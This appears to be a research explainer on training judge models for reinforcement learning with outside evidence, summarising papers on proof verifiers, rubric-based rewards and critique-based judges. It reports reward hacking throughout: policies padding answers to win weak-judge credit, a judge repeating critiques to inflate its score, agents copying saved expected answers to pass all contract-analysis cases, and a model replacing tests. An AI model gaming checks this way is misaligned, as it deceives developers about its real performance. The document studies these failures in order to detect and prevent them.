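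Developers can use a model's admission to find and close a loophole. If they instead use it to lower the reward for the answer in question, training will discourage admissions, just as Google's accidental penalty discouraged mentions of shortcuts.

To measure v and f, a developer needs cases where the truth is known, such as tasks with a planted loophole and a hidden record of whether the model used it. The developer could also use that record to train the confession judge on manipulation it would not have found by itself. It is still unknown whether a model that is honest about planted loopholes will also be honest about ones that nobody planted.

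## Tying the judge to outside evidence

A hidden record of whether a model used a planted loophole is useful because the model cannot edit it. Developers can apply the same idea to any judge by training or testing it on evidence that the model being judged did not produce.

### Four kinds of outside evidence

The table orders the options from strongest to weakest, based on how much of each verdict still depends on a model's reading of the output.

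| Evidence | What decides the grade | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Executed tests and proof checkers | A program, for every output | The tests or the formal statement may not match the task |
| Answer keys on part of the data | A stored answer where one exists, a judge elsewhere | The judge may be worse on tasks without a key |
| Human-graded samples | A judge that learned from people's grades | New outputs may differ from the ones people graded |
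| Written criteria | A judge that applies the criteria | The judge may misapply them, and they may leave something out |

Proof checkers such as Lean and Isabelle provide the strongest outside evidence. If a proof written in their formal language compiles, it is a correct proof of the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended theorem. Most work has no such checker, and even mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language.

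### DeepSeekMath-V2: a judge trained on human-scored proofs

Rewarding correct final answers doesn't work for proofs, because many theorems have no numerical answer and bad reasoning can lead to a correct answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to judge proofs written in ordinary language, then used its scores to train a model that writes proofs.

They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof 0. The judge, which they call the verifier, learned to describe a proof's flaws and then score it. If the experts gave a proof s and the verifier gave it s′, the verifier's reward was

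1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier could still earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while describing flaws that weren't there. The mathematicians therefore graded some of the verifier's analyses too, and Shao and colleagues used those grades to train a meta-verifier, a second model that checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But those quality figures came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to raise them, so they are weak evidence on their own.

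The proof writer produces a proof followed by an analysis and score of its own work. Without special training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Its reward, leaving out a check on the format, is

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the writer's score for the same proof, and m is the meta-verification grade for the writer's analysis. The table shows the reward when m is 1.

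| Verifier's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A writer whose proof has failed gets 0.24 for admitting it and nothing for claiming success, so it has a reason to grade itself accurately. It has a much stronger reason to write a good proof. However, s is the verifier's opinion. If the verifier misses a flaw and gives the proof a 1, a writer that reports the flaw and scores itself 0 loses 0.24. The reward therefore trains the writer to grade itself as the verifier would, even when the verifier is wrong.

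As the writer improves, its remaining errors become harder to find, so the verifier needs new training data. At first people labelled the new proofs with the verifier's help. Later a program did it in three steps:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a flaw.
3. If enough of the lowest-scoring analyses hold up, the proof receives their score. If no analysis contains a real flaw, it receives a 1. The program discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

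In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, though they don't give a figure. The rule for full marks is the weak point because it treats a failure to find flaws as evidence that there are none. Repeated analyses help when the verifier detects a flaw only some of the time. If it always misses a certain kind of flaw, a proof with only that kind gets a 1, and the next verifier is trained to accept such proofs too, much as a majority vote reinforces a common mistake.

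The final model writes and checks proofs. On the hardest problems, it began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six problems and earned partial credit on another.

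These results are much better evidence than the paper's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on easier problems, in which DeepSeek's own verifier did the grading. The model's proofs passed all 64 checks on the problems it fully solved, and on the others it usually identified the real faults in its proofs. The contest scores don't show how much the reward for self-grading contributed, since the trained verifier and the very large search also helped. Seed-Prover also solved five of the six Olympiad problems without a trained judge, by writing formal proofs that a program can check.

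### Kimi K2: from checkable tasks to subjective ones

DeepSeek's experts graded the same kind of work that the verifier later judged. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a more ambitious method that is meant to use tasks with checkable answers to improve a judge of creative writing and open-ended questions.

Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, acts as the policy when it writes several responses to a prompt and as the critic when it compares them in pairs against written criteria. Some criteria, such as clarity and relevance, apply to every request, while human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of request. The developers first trained the critic on human and other preference data. During reinforcement learning, they keep updating it on the policy's latest answers to problems that a program can check, with the aim of keeping the critic's standards current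 as the policy changes.

Two of the criteria target the tricks described in earlier sections. A response must not open by complimenting the user, and it must not include any sentence explaining why it is a good response. The second rule keeps the model's account of its work out of the text that the critic grades. The criteria also discourage hedging and disclaimers, and the developers acknowledge that this may favour confident answers to questions that call for caution.

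The report asserts that accuracy on checkable tasks carries over to subjective ones, but it doesn't compare a critic that received these updates with one that did not. K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models in a public vote in July 2025, but that ranking doesn't isolate the critic's contribution. Some carry-over is plausible, since practice at checking maths might help a critic notice that an essay contradicts itself or ignores an instruction. It is harder to see how that practice would help it judge whether a condolence letter sounds sincere. A direct test would collect human preferences between essays, keep them out of training, and measure whether the critic agrees with them more after its updates on maths and code.

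An agent's judgement of its own work can improve during training. In *StraTA* (2026), an agent judged which of its own steps were mistakes while it learned household and shopping tasks in simulation. Over 50 training steps, its agreement with GPT-5.5 rose from 72.6% to 90.1%, and its F1 score for identifying the mistakes rose from 77.1% to 84.9%. The reference for both scores was another model. Programs can check success in these simulations, so the study doesn't show whether the improvement carries over to tasks without such a check.

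A critic can be accurate and still be useless as a reward. *RLVP* (2026) used a model to detect rule violations in its own actions when every attempt at the task had failed and the outcome gave no guidance. The critic caught every violation that a fixed rule caught, but had a false-alarm rate of about 6%. Training on the fixed rule worked in every run, while training on the critic had no effect. A frozen critic failed in the same way, so the problem was the false alarms rather than changes in the critic during training. If only 10 of 1,000 actions break a rule, a critic that catches all 10 and wrongly flags 6% of the rest produces about 59 false alarms, and 86% of its flags are wrong.

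### Written criteria under training pressure

Criteria written by people or stronger models come from outside the policy, but a model still decides whether an output meets them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of training a policy against such a judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric, and used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models from different companies applied the same rubrics, but only for evaluation.

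With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's reward rose much less and levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues then looked at criteria for which the judge had just started to give credit:

exploitation rate = newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / all newly credited criteria

Both counts weight each criterion by its importance. In medicine the rate rose from 39% to 65%, and in science from 63% to 75%. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards. Borderline criteria can gain or lose credit by chance, so part of the initial 39% may have nothing to do with learning, and the rise is better evidence of exploitation than the initial rate.

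Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria. That figure would have poorly predicted how the judge performed as a reward, because training favours outputs a judge overrates.

The undeserved credits fell into three groups of similar size. The judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted content that was on topic but not specific enough. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions.

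Scores on HealthBench, the medical benchmark from the self-preference tests, diverged in the same way. Under the weak judge, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the strong judge, the score was still improving when training ended.

Better judging did not fix faults in the rubrics. When the panel's models used the medical rubrics, they preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged overall quality without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

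The rubrics probably explain much of this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Rubric writers can easily list facts that a good answer should mention, but listing every false or irrelevant thing it should leave out is nearly impossible, so a policy can gain by adding material. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational, and they ran each configuration only once. The panel also consists of models, which may share the judges' weaknesses, although its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

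Several later methods try to make criteria harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the policy doesn't train against a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training starts. *Reward Engine* (2026) tests a reward against examples designed to fool it, retests every repair on all the earlier examples, and freezes the result. These methods can remove known loopholes, but they add outside evidence only if someone has independently established which test examples are good and which are bad.

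Judging a learner's attempts again by different criteria is one way to tell whether it has mastered the task or only the original criteria. *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (2026) did this with agents that learn to act in a simulated environment. Under the original criteria, an agent that could read them while learning beat one that could not by about 24 percentage points. When the researchers judged the same attempts by criteria that followed the instructions more faithfully, the first agent succeeded 45.0% of the time and the second 47.2%. The first agent's lead fell by an estimated 25.9 points, though the 95% interval is wide, from 4.7 to 54.4.

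### Judges that learn from human critiques

A person's reasons for a verdict contain more information than the verdict alone. A judge that only has to choose the better of two responses can be right half the time by guessing. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the judge's critique was wrong or beside the point in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

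They therefore gave a judge extra reward when its critique made the same main points as a human critique of the same responses. Another model compared the two critiques. On 49 hand-labelled examples, GPT-5 mini correctly judged whether a critique was sound 49% of the time on its own and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique.

The judge could still exploit the reward. An early version of the reward was based on recall, the share of the human's points that the judge also made, so the judge learned to pad its critiques with as many complaints as possible. If the human made four points, a list of 20 complaints that includes all four has perfect recall.

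Wang and colleagues switched to F1, which also accounts for the share of the judge's points that match a person's. In longer runs, the reward for critiques rose while the judge's choices became less accurate, and late in these runs the judge began to repeat the same critique. If a person made two points and the judge makes one of them along with three irrelevant ones, its F1 score is 0.33, below the 0.5 required for the extra reward. If the judge states the matching point six more times and the comparison counts every repetition, F1 rises to 0.58. The researchers responded by telling the comparison model to check for repeated arguments first.

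With that protection, training the judge on critiques helped. Policies trained with the resulting judge won 52% and lost 39% of comparisons against policies trained with a judge that had learned only from verdicts. Their answers were shorter, so padding doesn't explain the advantage. Four other models decided the comparisons, so the size of the improvement for human readers is uncertain.

### When the outside evidence leaks, misleads or doesn't generalise

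*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes months of running systems in which one model rewrites another's instructions to raise its score. Most of the work was legal document review. The paper reports several failures in which the system had outside evidence but couldn't rely on it.

In one evaluation, agents with access to files found saved results from earlier evaluations, copied the expected answers and passed all 47 contract-analysis cases. After the developers deleted the saved results and took away the agents' tools, the agents passed 32 cases (68.1%). The drop probably overstates the cheating a little, because some agents without tools kept trying to use them until the developers changed the prompt.

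A mistake in the test set exposed the copying. One case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious contract violation. No honest analysis would find this, so a perfect score meant something had gone wrong. The developers now add such impossible cases on purpose.

In another case, a software fault changed some human labels from "violation" to "no violation". The agent had correctly flagged missing tax clauses, but the corrupted labels made those flags look like errors, so the system deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

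The system also tuned a judge of code quality until it gave exactly the same score as human engineers on 80% of a 15-item tuning set. On the full set of 54 items, agreement was 51.9%. The full set includes the tuning items, which implies that the judge matched the labels on 16 of the other 39, or about 41%. Overfitting to the tuning set could explain the drop, but so could a difference in the labels. Engineers scored the 15 tuning items, while a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. The judge may have disagreed with that model on items where it would have agreed with a person.

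Rewriting the judge's criteria over four rounds did not improve its agreement on the full set. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. The developers concluded that fixed checks should be able to reject a change even when a model approves it. In about 50 rounds of revision, the fixed checks and repeat evaluations stopped 13 changes. Six of those had passed a model's review and then lowered the measured score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

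### How much evidence, and how often

Developers need to check more outputs when the problem is rarer. If people check 100 randomly chosen outputs that a judge accepted and find no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. In the LeetCode experiments, the model replaced the tests in only 0.09% of its responses before training. A random sample of 100 responses would have had a 9% chance of containing an example, and developers would have needed about 3,300 responses for a 95% chance. Once half the responses were hacks, five would have been enough. Small samples taken throughout training are therefore more useful for catching a growing problem than one large sample at the start.

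A sample is also evidence only about the policy that produced it. In the critique experiments, Wang and colleagues trained a small model to predict the quality of critiques that had no human-written counterpart. When they left this predictor fixed, it became less accurate as the judge it was grading changed, but it stayed accurate when they kept updating it on new critiques that did have human counterparts. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) also starts from the observation that a fixed critic can become poorly matched to a policy as the policy improves.

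This seems to conflict with the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, in which an updated judge did much more damage than a frozen one. But the predictor learned from fresh comparisons with human critiques, whereas their updated judge changed along with a policy that was training on faulty self-grades. Updating keeps a judge current only if it brings in new outside evidence.

*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) describes one such update for written criteria. A model reads reports of failed and successful runs and proposes criteria that would separate them, giving priority to failures that no existing criterion caught. It also sharpens criteria that flag nearly every run. The method still depends on the outside check to identify which runs failed.

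Evidence takes computing time as well as human effort. Adding human critiques and the updated predictor lengthened each training step by 26% for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 17% for one with 32 billion. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a run with 100 test cases in which proposing and reviewing a change used about 15,000 tokens and measuring its effect used 45 million.

A warning sign that is easier to measure can reduce the number of resource-intensive checks. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy answer questions with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write those answers without the rubric. This difference shrank as the policy absorbed the rubric. Under the weak judge, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked, while nothing in the training reward indicated that training should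 stop. The signal is self-reported because it comes from the policy's own probabilities. It was informative here partly because training did not reward it, and adding it to the reward would create the same problems as other intrinsic rewards.

### Work that nobody can check directly

Some work, such as a ten-year research plan, has no test, no answer key and no person who can grade it reliably. The plan's results will arrive too late to train the model that wrote it, and experts may disagree about its merits today.

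Part of such work can usually be checked. A reviewer can confirm that the cited experiments exist, that the budget adds up and that the proposed measurements are possible. A reviewer can also check whether the flaws a model reports are real, as DeepSeek's meta-verifier does. This takes less skill than finding the flaws, so a person who could not have found a problem in the plan may still be able to confirm it. This works only for problems that the model reports, and a plan can pass all of these checks and still pursue the wrong question.

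A developer can also measure a judge on similar tasks where the truth is known. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge so they can see when a policy starts to exploit those biases and test whether an automated monitor detects it. Applying the results to tasks where the truth is unknown assumes that the judge fails in similar ways on both. Krumdick and colleagues found a reason to doubt this assumption. GPT-4o agreed with human graders much less on questions it could not answer itself, and the tasks that nobody can check are likely to include many such questions.
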